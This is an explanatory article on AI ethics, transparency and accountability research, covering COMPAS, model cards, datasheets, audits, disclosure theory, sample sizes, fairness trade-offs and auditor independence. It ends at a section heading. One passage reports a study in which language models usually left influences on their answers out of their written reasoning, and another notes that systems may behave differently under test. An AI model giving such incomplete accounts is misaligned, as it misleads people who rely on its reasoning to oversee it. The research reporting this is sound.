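# AI ethics, transparency and accountability research as a route to safer AI: what it has delivered so far

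## What this research is and how it is meant to make AI safer

AI ethics, transparency and accountability research studies how organisations build and use AI systems, whom those systems fail, and how to make the organisations fix the failures. Computer scientists do much of the work, together with lawyers, social scientists, journalists and campaign groups. Since about 2016 they have developed practices that many companies and public bodies now follow in some form: ethics codes, standard documents for datasets and models, audits, impact assessments, methods for explaining a system's output, and public records of failures.

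In this field, transparency means making information about a system, its data, its tests or its use available to people outside the team that built it. Accountability goes further, in that someone must answer for the system's behaviour and others must be able to make them correct it. The field's working assumption is that transparency helps bring about accountability and that the two together produce better systems.

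### Where the field came from

The best-known early case is ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation into COMPAS, a program that scores people under arrest on their risk of committing further crimes. Courts in several American states used such scores when setting bail, and in some states judges saw them at sentencing. The reporters chose Broward County in Florida and obtained the scores of over 7,000 people whom police there had arrested during 2013 and 2014. They then looked up who had faced new charges within two years, which was also how the program's makers defined reoffending.

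Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled 44.9% of black defendants higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labeled 47.7% of white defendants lower risk, compared with 28.0% of black defendants. The program's overall error rate was about the same for both groups, so a single accuracy figure would have hidden these differences. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, rejected the analysis and kept the program's exact calculations secret, calling them proprietary.

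Two years later, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In October of the same year, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Arab News, 2018), a reprint of a Reuters report, described programs that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked down any résumé containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters relied on five anonymous sources, and Amazon declined to comment on the tool.

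Outsiders or leakers revealed all three problems after the software had been built, and in two cases after it was on the market. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) also complained, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, that errors surfaced only after people had started using a model, and that any documentation supplied with it gave little information about how well it performed or for whom.

A research community was forming around the same complaint. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning had been running for over four years when its organisers and others set up a full conference, now called ACM FAccT (the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). It first met at New York University's law school in February 2018 under the name FAT*, with 17 peer-reviewed papers and an expected audience of more than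 450. Google and Facebook Research were among the funders, even though the field studies their products. The 2026 conference received a record 985 submissions and accepted 325 papers, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). Of the accepted papers, 115 were mainly about evaluating systems and 32 mainly about developing and deploying them.

### Codes, datasheets and model cards

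An ethics code is the simplest of the practices. A company, government or industry alliance publishes the principles it intends to follow, such as privacy, fairness or human control. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cited a count of at least 63 initiatives that had issued such statements, along with the usual criticism that the statements are vague and include no means of enforcement. A promise to avoid unfair bias, for example, does not specify which error rate to measure or how large a difference is too large. The codes are still useful for auditing, and Raji and colleagues built on this use. An auditor needs a standard to test a system against, and can use a company's own published principles where no law or industry norm supplies one.

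In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the people who make a dataset write an equivalent for it by answering a set of questions. The questions fall into seven groups, which follow the stages of the dataset's life.

| Group | What the dataset's makers explain |
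| --- | --- |
| Motivation | Why they made it, for whom, and who paid |
| Composition | What each item represents, whether the sample is representative, which groups of people appear in it |
| Collection process | How they obtained the data, what they paid the workers, whether the people in it consented |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data |
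| Uses | Which tasks it suits and which it should not serve |
| Distribution | Who can get it and under what licence |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it and corrects errors |

A datasheet informs people who are thinking of using a dataset. Writing one also makes the dataset's creators think about what they are doing while they can still change it. For this reason, Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process, and they worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

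Gebru and colleagues also tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The final version of *Datasheets for Datasets* reports that teams answered legal and ethical questions more readily when these were mixed in with ordinary questions about collection or use than when they had their own section. After lawyers reviewed the draft, the researchers removed questions that asked outright about compliance with regulations and added factual questions from which a reader could work out the answer. This was sensible drafting, and it suggests that companies are more guarded when a document might later appear in court. Gebru and colleagues state plainly that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, so the reader has to rely on its makers' account.

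A model card documents a trained model, much as a datasheet documents a dataset. The developer writes one or two pages in nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The core of the card is the results section, where the developer breaks test results down by group and by combinations of groups, because a model can do well on women and on old people overall but badly on old women.

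Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists harmless intended uses, such as finding the cheerful pictures in an album, and excludes judging emotion. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, while for men as a whole it tended to miss smiles. Someone choosing software for a retirement home's photos could use these results. The card has no results by skin type because the test photographs weren't labelled for it.

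Mitchell and colleagues' other example compares two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. The model card did not cause this improvement. Users had run into the problem and the developers had fixed it before the card recorded the difference. Mitchell and colleagues claim only that routine cards might help teams catch such faults earlier. They also concede that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format tightly enough to prevent misleading cards.

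The format caught on anyway. By 2022 the *Model Card Guidebook* from Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of models, described cards as standard practice at many large organisations and offered a template and a form-filling tool. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, now publish much longer system cards about their safety tests and safeguards.

### Audits and impact assessments

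An audit tests a particular system against a stated standard. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds two conditions: the testers must be separate from the engineers who built the system, and the audit must aim to hold someone to account. A paper on the fairness of an abstract class of algorithms is not an audit. The paper describes four steps. The auditor finds out what harm to look for, often from the people suffering it, chooses a standard, measures the system, and takes the result to somebody who can act on it.

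An audit is internal if the developer's own staff do it and external if outsiders do. Birhane and colleagues instead classify audits by whether the auditor has a contract with the target, so a consultancy paid by the company counts as internal. Such a firm is outside the company but still depends on it for future work. This difference in definitions matters when comparing studies.

The most detailed procedure for internal audits is the 2020 framework by Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

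In scoping, the product team hands over its requirements document and the principles it claims to follow, and the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. In mapping, the auditors identify who works on the product, interview them, and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and ranking the consequences. In artifact collection, they work through a list of documents the team should already have, including datasheets and model cards. If one is missing, they make the team write it or write it themselves.

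The auditors then test the system with inputs chosen to make it fail, and grade each risk high, middle or low by how likely the failure is and how bad it would be. In the reflection stage they compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. Managers may also decide to drop the product. Everything is recorded in a file so that a later reader could reconstruct who decided what.

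Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The auditors would find that the booth excludes autistic people and others who smile differently, and that the training photographs skew young, with about 78% of the faces under 46. These problems are easy to fix with more varied data and an opt-in button. The other client wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could leave a child dead, so the audit might well end with the project being cancelled.

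Neither example is evidence that the method works, because neither involved an actual audit. Raji and colleagues argue by analogy with aerospace, medical devices and finance, where audits have a long record, and they cite a rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights. But they acknowledge that internal audits in such industries are one part of a larger system of required checks. Airlines, for example, also have regulators and accident investigators. The auditors in their framework work for the same company as the people they audit. The framework also leaves open how close to equal the error rates have to be.

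External auditors have the opposite problem. Nobody pays them to be kind, and nobody has to let them in. Many can run only a black-box audit, in which they feed inputs to a system and study the outputs without seeing the training data or the model itself. They usually arrive after the system is in use, when it has already done some damage, and the company may retaliate or attack their methods. (The outside evaluators who now test some frontier models by agreement with the developer fall somewhere in between.)

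Only some AI audits lead to the accountability outcomes their auditors want, according to a review by Birhane and colleagues that defined impact generously enough to include media coverage. The review covered 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, as well as audits by journalists, civil society, governments, law firms and consultancies. The impact of the academic work was often unclear, though some of it drew press coverage and occasionally the target changed its system. Journalists' audits had led to regulatory action, lawsuits and reforms, and campaign groups' audits had led to court victories and moratoriums. Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, got the government to reverse its use of an algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades. The reviewers chose prominent examples from outside academia, so their comparison shows what each kind of auditor can achieve but not how often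 they succeed.

In an impact assessment, an organisation writes down before deployment whom a system could harm and how it will prevent that harm. In Raji and colleagues' framework, the assessors identify the social, economic and cultural harms the system could cause in its setting, and judge how far the setting makes those harms worse. A photo booth and a child protection service might use equally inaccurate models, and only an analysis of the setting shows that errors in child protection do more harm. Assessing a system this early is attractive, but it means the assessors have to predict the harms, and people use systems in ways that designers did not foresee.

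### Explanations and incident records

Explanation methods produce an account of why a system gave a particular output. For an image classifier, this may be a map of the pixels that most influenced the answer. For a credit model, it may be a list of the factors that counted against the applicant. For a language model, it is often the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that the purpose of an explanation depends on the reader. Engineers want explanations for debugging. Someone rejected by a system may want to contest the decision or learn how to do better next time, and a regulator may want to check the basis for it. Advice on how to do better is useful only if the model is sound. If a faulty model marks an applicant down for her postcode, she learns nothing about her creditworthiness from being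 told so.

An explanation can also be plausible but incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a test of 11 language models whose answers responded to influences in the surrounding context. By default, the models mentioned those influences in their written reasoning only 20.7% of the time on average. When explicitly instructed to report them, they did so 100% of the time. The models could therefore report the influences but usually left them out, which is a problem for anyone who reads such reasoning to find out what drove an answer.

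Incident reports are accounts of AI systems causing harm, which journalists, researchers or volunteers collect in a public database so that patterns across cases become visible. One such database, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incident and Controversy Repository, draws on contributions from journalism professionals and held over 800 cases when Raji, Kumar and colleagues used it. Aviation and road transport have a stronger system, in which official bodies investigate accidents. When self-driving cars from Uber and Tesla killed people, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and named specific missing safeguards, such as an alert when the driver's hands leave the wheel. A volunteer database has no investigators and no power to demand records. It contains only the incidents that somebody noticed and wrote up, and it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody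 knows how many systems were running without incident.

### From information to repair

None of these practices changes a system directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that transparency alone guarantees neither accountability nor redress. A practice leads to a safer system through five steps: someone produces information, someone uses it, the developer comes under pressure or a duty to act, the developer changes the system, and the change holds in use. The process can fail at any step, and there are real cases of failure at each one.

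Some transparency research examines whether disclosure rules produce the information people need. A Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data, including whether the data contain personal information. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, observe that such summaries are not enough for the purposes people have in mind. A developer can comply fully with the law and still leave people unable to find out whether their own records are in the data, because that would require some way to query the dataset. It is also hard for outsiders to check a summary, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it on request.

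Users may not read the guidance a company publishes about its AI system. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, at its default setting, and the service wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But its blog posts and sales campaigns had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to go higher, according to Raji and colleagues, was buried in manuals that users did not read. At least one police client said it had not known that the default needed changing.

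Sometimes people know that a system fails and keep using it anyway. New York's transit authority ran a trial of face recognition with a reported error rate of 100% and continued the programme. No one had both the duty and the power to stop it.

When pressure does work, the developer may fix only what the critics measured. *Saving Face* (2020) reports October 2019 tests of several commercial face-analysis services. Amazon and Microsoft had released new versions of theirs after public audits of how well they classified gender. Every service except Clarifai did better on gender classification than on other tasks, such as estimating age. Clarifai was also the only one that had not been through a public gender audit, and it had larger gaps between groups on that task. These results suggest that companies mainly improved the task that was audited. Telling two categories apart may also be easier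 than estimating an age, though that would not explain Clarifai's results.

Amazon's engineers edited their hiring programs to treat "women's" and other terms neutrally. Insiders quoted by Arab News said this was no guarantee against bias, because the programs might find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. The programs had already learned to favour verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' résumés, so neutralising individual words did not remove the learned preference for men.

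### What a study can measure

Researchers can look for results at different points along this chain, so two studies that both find that a practice "works" may have measured very different things. The outcomes below run from the weakest evidence of greater safety to the strongest.

| Outcome | What the researcher observes | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents published | How many systems have a card, datasheet or audit report | Whether the contents are true and whether anybody reads them |
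| Problems noticed | Whether readers or auditors find a fault | Whether anyone acts |
| Decisions changed | Whether a buyer, manager or judge chooses differently | Whether the choice is better, and what happens to everyone else the system affects |
| Systems changed | Whether the developer corrects or withdraws the system | Whether the correction works outside the test |
| Harm reduced | Whether fewer people suffer wrongful arrests, refusals or injuries | Whether the practice was the cause |

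Transparency can help change a decision without changing the system behind it. ProPublica describes the case of Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, the defence called one of the program's creators, Tim Brennan, who testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months. Transparency had helped Zilly, but the next defendant still faced the same software.

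Likewise, the toxicity program's improvement between versions 1 and 5 is a change in the system. The developers of the model card measured it on artificial sentences, made by inserting identity words into templates. Finding out whether fewer gay and lesbian commenters then had their posts flagged would take data from live websites. Even a fall in real complaints would not show that an audit caused it, because a company that fixes a fault after an audit may have been about to fix it anyway, or may have replaced the whole model for commercial reasons. Researchers need a comparison, ideally with similar systems that nobody audited.

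Lower outcomes still have value. Documents can help people notice faults, which they must do before they can deliberately repair them. Lower outcomes are also far easier to study. Researchers can count model cards online, but to count prevented wrongful arrests they need police records and may not succeed even with them.

### Why ethics research bears on reliability

Research on AI ethics also concerns whether systems work reliably. Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that reliability should not be treated as a separate matter for engineers, because many deployed systems do not work. Companies, policymakers and even critics of AI tend to assume that these systems do what their makers claim, and then debate whether the results are fair, private or open to abuse. The paper cites a review that found few AI ethics guidelines acknowledged that a system might not perform as advertised.

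To support the claim they took the incident repository's cases, kept the 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself had caused the harm, and sorted them by what had gone wrong. Four families came out:

- Impossible tasks. No software can infer criminality from a face, because faces do not contain that information.
- Engineering failures. Idaho set limits on disabled people's care budgets with a formula whose builders had thrown out two-thirds of the records because of errors, and used the rest.
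- Failures after deployment. A Google search feature, asked what to do about a seizure, returned the list of things not to do.
- Failures of communication, where a vendor exaggerates or lies about what the product can do. Rekognition's threshold belongs here.

One of their cases shows how people can be harmed. In 2015 a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had cheated on English exams for British visas, and it classed 97% of the UK tests as suspicious. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results and began cancelling visas. About 12,500 people appealed their immigration decisions, and 3,600 won. This was unjust, but the more basic objection is that a system that flags nearly every test can't identify who cheated.

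The cases that launched the field are usually remembered for bias, but the systems were also unreliable, which strengthens the argument that this research can make AI safer. ProPublica found racial disparities in COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and also found that only 20% of the people it predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so. Amazon's hiring tool was biased against women, but it also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and by the end its results were close to random.

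Fairness tests can miss the fact that a tool doesn't work. Audits of hiring software often compute an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and accept any ratio of 0.8 or higher. Suppose a program ignores the résumés and picks one applicant in ten by lottery. On average it selects 10% of the men and 10% of the women, so its impact ratio is 1.0 and it passes, but it is useless to the employer and insulting to the applicants. Raji and colleagues note that such audits rarely mention checking whether the tool predicts who will be a good employee.

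The 283 cases are failures that journalists had noticed, so they show that dysfunction is common enough to fill a long list and takes many forms, but not what share of deployed systems is dysfunctional. It is also hard to define what it means for a system to work. Raji and colleagues first considered fitness for the intended use, but the intended use may be impossible. They then considered meeting the vendor's own specification, which may be inadequate, and meeting the expectations of everyone involved, which takes in nearly all of ethics. They settled for classifying failures instead. They also called fears of losing control of AI extremely premature. That was a judgement about the systems of 2022, and the case for checking whether a benefits algorithm works does not depend on it.

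The internal-audit framework published two years earlier, which shares a lead author with the functionality paper, poses a sharper difficulty because it separates reliability from social harm. In it, Raji and colleagues compared AI to a power station that reliably produces electricity while polluting the river. The two papers can be reconciled by specifying whose needs a system must meet. A face-analysis program that fails on darker-skinned women does not work for them, even if it meets its engineering target on average. Reliability is therefore best understood as the degree to which a deployed system does what it is relied on to do, for every group it is used on. On that definition, the error gap, which is the difference between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups, measures a fault in the product, and much of what is called fairness research is quality control that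 should have been done before launch.

Better documentation and a smaller gap in error rates between groups can make an AI system more reliable without making the world better. For example, a surveillance system might recognise every face equally well and serve a government that jails its critics.

"Safer" therefore has a restricted meaning here, close to what engineers call functional safety. It means preventing harm from systems that people deploy and depend on even though the systems do not work well enough. A system becomes safer in this sense when its harmful errors in real use become rarer, including for the people it served worst. Closing the error gap by making results worse for everyone else does not make a system safer. Taking a system out of service counts as a safety improvement if its task was impossible and whatever replaces it harms fewer people.

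## What theory says disclosure and audits can and cannot achieve

Governments used disclosure to change companies' behaviour long before model cards existed. American companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish standardised accounts since the 1930s, and most packaged food in American shops has carried a nutrition label since 1994. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen such policies to find out why some succeed and others fail. They call the approach targeted transparency, in which a government compels an organisation to publish specific facts in a standard form to reduce a specific risk.

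### The case for disclosure

The theory describes a cycle that starts when a company has to publish facts it would rather keep private. Customers, investors or neighbours take those facts into account and choose differently. The company notices, works out why, and improves its product to win them back. Much of the theory's appeal is that nobody needs good motives. A restaurant owner who cares only about takings will still clean the kitchen if a bad hygiene grade drives customers away.

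Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County are the model case for disclosure. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to post a letter grade from A to C for their latest inspection in the window. Diners care about the grade, see it when they are choosing where to eat, and understand it at a glance. Fung and colleagues argue that people use information in their decisions only when it has all three qualities. Safety sheets for workplace chemicals do badly on the same test. They are long and technical, surveys suggest that workers understand only about 60% of what they contain, and a worker who does understand them may have no other job to go to. Model cards and datasheets are much more like the chemical sheets than the restaurant grades.

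Disclosure can also fail because the company does not change its behavior in response. American law requires large employers to give sixty days' notice of a mass layoff, but managers have already made the decision by then, so public anger comes too late to change it. A system card published on the day of a model's release has the same problem, at least for that release.

People may also respond to disclosure in ways that defeat its purpose. If shoppers read biscuit labels and switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed their behaviour without reducing heart disease. Companies also game the figures. Some factories reported lower toxic emissions after changing only how they estimated them, and hospitals that must publish death rates after surgery have a reason to turn away the sickest patients.

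Fung and colleagues had enough research to judge eight American disclosure policies. They rated three highly effective (company accounts, restaurant grades and mortgage lending data), three moderately effective (nutrition labels, toxic pollution reports and chemical safety sheets) and two ineffective (hospital safety reports and layoff notices).

The mortgage case is probably the best model for AI. American banks have to publish data on their home loans, including the race, sex and income of borrowers. Hardly any home buyers consult these data, but community groups used them to find patterns of discrimination, which they took to the banks. The banks listened because another law, the Community Reinvestment Act, makes regulators consider a bank's local lending before they approve a merger. Disclosure worked here because a small group of expert readers had bargaining power. Few members of the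 public will read a model card, but that may not matter if regulators or hospital purchasing departments do.

Even advocates of disclosure do not recommend it for every problem. Among other things, it needs an agreed way to measure improvement, users with real alternatives, and a society willing to accept uneven results. Congress banned leaded petrol rather than labelling it and letting drivers choose, because labels would have left some communities breathing more lead than others. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, add that standards may work better where policymakers want one specific outcome, such as the adoption of a safety practice. Many AI systems are poor candidates for disclosure on these grounds. Job applicants have no say in which hiring program an employer chooses, and defendants cannot choose the program that scores their risk.

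### What happened to the restaurant evidence

The best evidence that disclosure reduces actual harm also came from the Los Angeles restaurant grades, but it did not hold up when researchers examined a longer period. Economists had compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When the researchers applied the original method to southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

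In their reply, the original economists, Jin and Leslie (2019), stand by the fall relative to central and northern California but report that it is statistically insignificant relative to the rest of southern California. If the outbreak was regional, the southern comparison is more reliable.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. The early steps of the cycle therefore still have support, but the step from better scores to fewer sick people has lost most of its support. Nearly 30 places around the world had adopted restaurant grading in the meantime, and officials or commentators had cited the illness figure in 61% of the adoption debates that the researchers identified. The scores can also be unreliable. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil set up, has noted later findings of grade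 inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

An evaluation of a disclosure rule for AI could go wrong in the same way if error rates were already falling across the industry.

### Seeing without the power to act

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, doubt the assumption behind disclosure that people who can see inside a system can govern it. They set out ten limitations of transparency. The most serious for AI is that exposure does little to change an organisation that has no reason to fear it. Data brokers, who trade in personal information, have so far withstood every demand for openness, and people who see an abuse continue after it is exposed may become more cynical. A company can also hide the one important fact in thousands of pages that nobody asked for. Disclosure also relies on individuals to find the information, interpret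 it and act on it, even if they lack the time or have no other supplier to switch to.

Ananny and Crawford want investigators to look across a system, at the people and institutions it connects, and not only inside it at the code. *Transparent to whom*, a paper from the same year, argues that without a critical audience, nobody can hold an algorithm accountable.

Defenders of disclosure can accept most of this. Fung and colleagues built their theory around users who can act, and they list penalties and rigorous enforcement among what a good policy needs. Defenders and critics disagree mainly about cases where no such user exists yet. The critics have a strong argument there, but publication sometimes creates the audience. ProPublica got its COMPAS scores through a public-records request, and much of a research field grew up around what it found. If the county had been able to refuse the request,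 an audience would have had nothing to criticize.

### Ethics washing and audit washing

Ethics codes are open to a further objection, because a code publishes intentions and no facts about any system. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cites at least 84 sets of AI principles and observes that they have converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Medicine can make use of such abstract principles because of what surrounds them, and AI development lacks all of it:

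- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. Private developers owe their main duty to shareholders.
- Medicine has centuries of argument about what a good doctor does. Developers come from many disciplines with no such common history.
- Ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies turn medical principles into rules for particular cases. Developers have no proven method for doing this.
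- Law and the profession can punish a doctor who breaks the rules.

When a company promises fairness, its engineers decide what the word means. Two firms can sign the same statement and build systems that treat the same applicant in opposite ways without either breaking its promise. Critics call it ethics washing when companies use such statements to look responsible and hold off regulation. Mittelstadt finds the charge difficult to dismiss because public commitments give policymakers a reason not to legislate.

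AI could develop safeguards in response to failures, as medicine did, though medicine took about a century. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, and formal research ethics came after the crimes of Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt grants that a principled approach would count as a success if it led to regulation requiring developers to protect users. Published principles can also have legal force, because a company in the United States that breaks a public promise may face a charge of deceiving consumers.

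An audit is harder to fake than a promise, but it can also mislead. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "audit washing" for internal audits that give false assurance. A vendor can mislead without lying by commissioning a competent audit of one narrow question, such as the impact ratio, and then advertising the whole product as audited.

Defenders of internal audits argue that internal auditors get better access and cooperation than outsiders do, and Ojewale and colleagues agree that well-designed internal audits may help hold a company to account. This defence is fair if outsiders can read the audit's scope, standard and results, but weak if the company publishes only the verdict. Of the 390 audit tools they surveyed, only 2 help auditors communicate what they found and 14 support advocacy, while 195 help people set or manage standards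 and 126 help them measure performance.

### How many people an audit has to test

An honest auditor with full cooperation can still miss a problem by testing too few people. For example, if a face-matching program makes errors on 5% of men and 10% of women, a small test may not detect the difference.

Two conventions determine the size of the test. The significance level is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and they usually aim for 80%. A standard formula then gives the number of people to test in each group:

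n = [ z₁ × √(2m(1 − m)) + z₂ × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) ]² / (a − b)²

Here n is the number of people per group, a and b are the two true error rates (0.05 and 0.10), and m is their average (0.075). From the normal distribution, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. The square of the bracket is about 1.086. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives a little over 434, so the auditor needs 435 men and 435 women.

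With 100 people in each group, the auditor would miss the gap nearly three times in four. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more people. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 people per group, 1% from 2% about 2,300, and 5% from 6% about 8,200.

Small groups make this worse. If older women are 5% of a service's users, an auditor who samples users at random has to test about 8,700 people to reach 435 older women. The auditor also has to know the right answer for each of them. If the audit measures false alarms, only women who gave no cause for alarm count towards the 435.

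A report of "no significant difference between groups" may mean only that the test was too small to detect one. Readers can learn little from a percentage in a model card without knowing how many people it is based on. Large gaps are much easier to catch. A few dozen people per group are enough to detect a difference between failure rates of 1% and 30%, so small outside teams can find such gaps without the company's help.

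### Fairness measures that cannot all be equal

More data will not settle some disputes about fairness. When ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants, Northpointe answered that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that a tool generally can't satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

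Four quantities are involved. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who do go on to reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly labels higher risk. For any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

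An example with two groups of 1,000 people shows why. A tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for both groups, so in each group 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 40% of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| People who reoffend | 300 | 500 |
| Reoffenders the tool catches (60%) | 180 | 300 |
| Everyone it labels higher risk (catches ÷ 0.6) | 300 | 500 |
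| Non-reoffenders it labels higher risk | 120 | 200 |
| All non-reoffenders | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 40% |

Someone in group B who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the damaging label as someone in group A who does not, although the groups have equal scores on the other two measures. The developer can bring group B's false positive rate down to 17%, but then at least one of the other measures must differ between the groups. If the tool still catches 60% of reoffenders in group B, the label is more reliable there than in group A, with a PPV of about 0.78. If the PPV stays at 0.6, the tool misses about 74% of group B's reoffenders.

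The conflict disappears when base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes, and it shrinks as the tool improves. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the example fall to about 4% and 10%, so a vendor can't use the mathematics to excuse a poor product. The measured base rates may also be wrong. In Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the study faced new charges within two years, but charges depend on policing as well as on the defendant's conduct. If officers arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, its measured base rate will be too high.

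An audit can report all of these measures, but it cannot settle which one should be equal, because that depends on who should bear the harm from the tool's mistakes. A court or legislature has a better claim to decide that than an auditor. Until someone does, a vendor and a critic can both publish accurate figures and still disagree.

### What outsiders can learn

An auditor's findings also depend on how much of the system the auditor can access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

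| Access | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Error rates, gaps between groups, examples of harmful output |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities behind each answer | How close the system came to a different answer |
| White-box | The full model, including the option to retrain it | Which inputs will break it, and whether a fault has gone or is merely hidden |
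| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, the developer's own test results | Where a fault came from and whether the developer knew |

Black-box testing is enough to prove many harms. It measures the behavior users encounter and requires no theory of how the model works. An outsider with access to Amazon's hiring program could have changed one word in a résumé and seen the score fall. But black-box auditors find only the faults their inputs trigger, and they can rarely identify the cause. Explaining Amazon's problem required knowledge of the training data.

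Some outsiders can't query the product itself. Birhane and colleagues mention an audit of Proctorio, a program that monitors students during online exams, in which the auditors tested OpenCV, the open-source software that Proctorio uses. Testing a substitute can reveal a likely fault, but the company can reply that its own version differs.

Developers object that deeper access would expose trade secrets and make the model easier to steal. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses through a controlled interface, or on the company's premises under a legal agreement, without holding a copy of the model. Whatever access auditors have, a system may still behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

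### Who pays the auditor

Auditors with deeper access usually work under a contract, and the company they audit usually pays them. For this reason, Birhane and colleagues classify even the "independent auditors" required by the EU's Digital Services Act as internal auditors. New York City's law on hiring software also leaves it to the industry to commission audits, and Meta paid the outside reviewer who checked its compliance with a housing-discrimination settlement.

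Economists have measured how much such dependence matters, though in factories. In Gujarat, a state in western India, heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the regulator on 473 plants. About half carried on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

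- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the true level exceeded it. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

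The trial is unusually strong evidence because it was randomised and measured the effect on plants' actual emissions. It can't show which of the four changes caused the effect, so it does not prove that changing who pays the auditors would be enough without the repeat measurements. The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants that broke the rules, and everyone knew the limit. An AI auditor paid from a public pool would be freer to report bad news, but nobody has yet set limits for most of the error rates in this field.

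## Controlled experiments with the people who build and use AI

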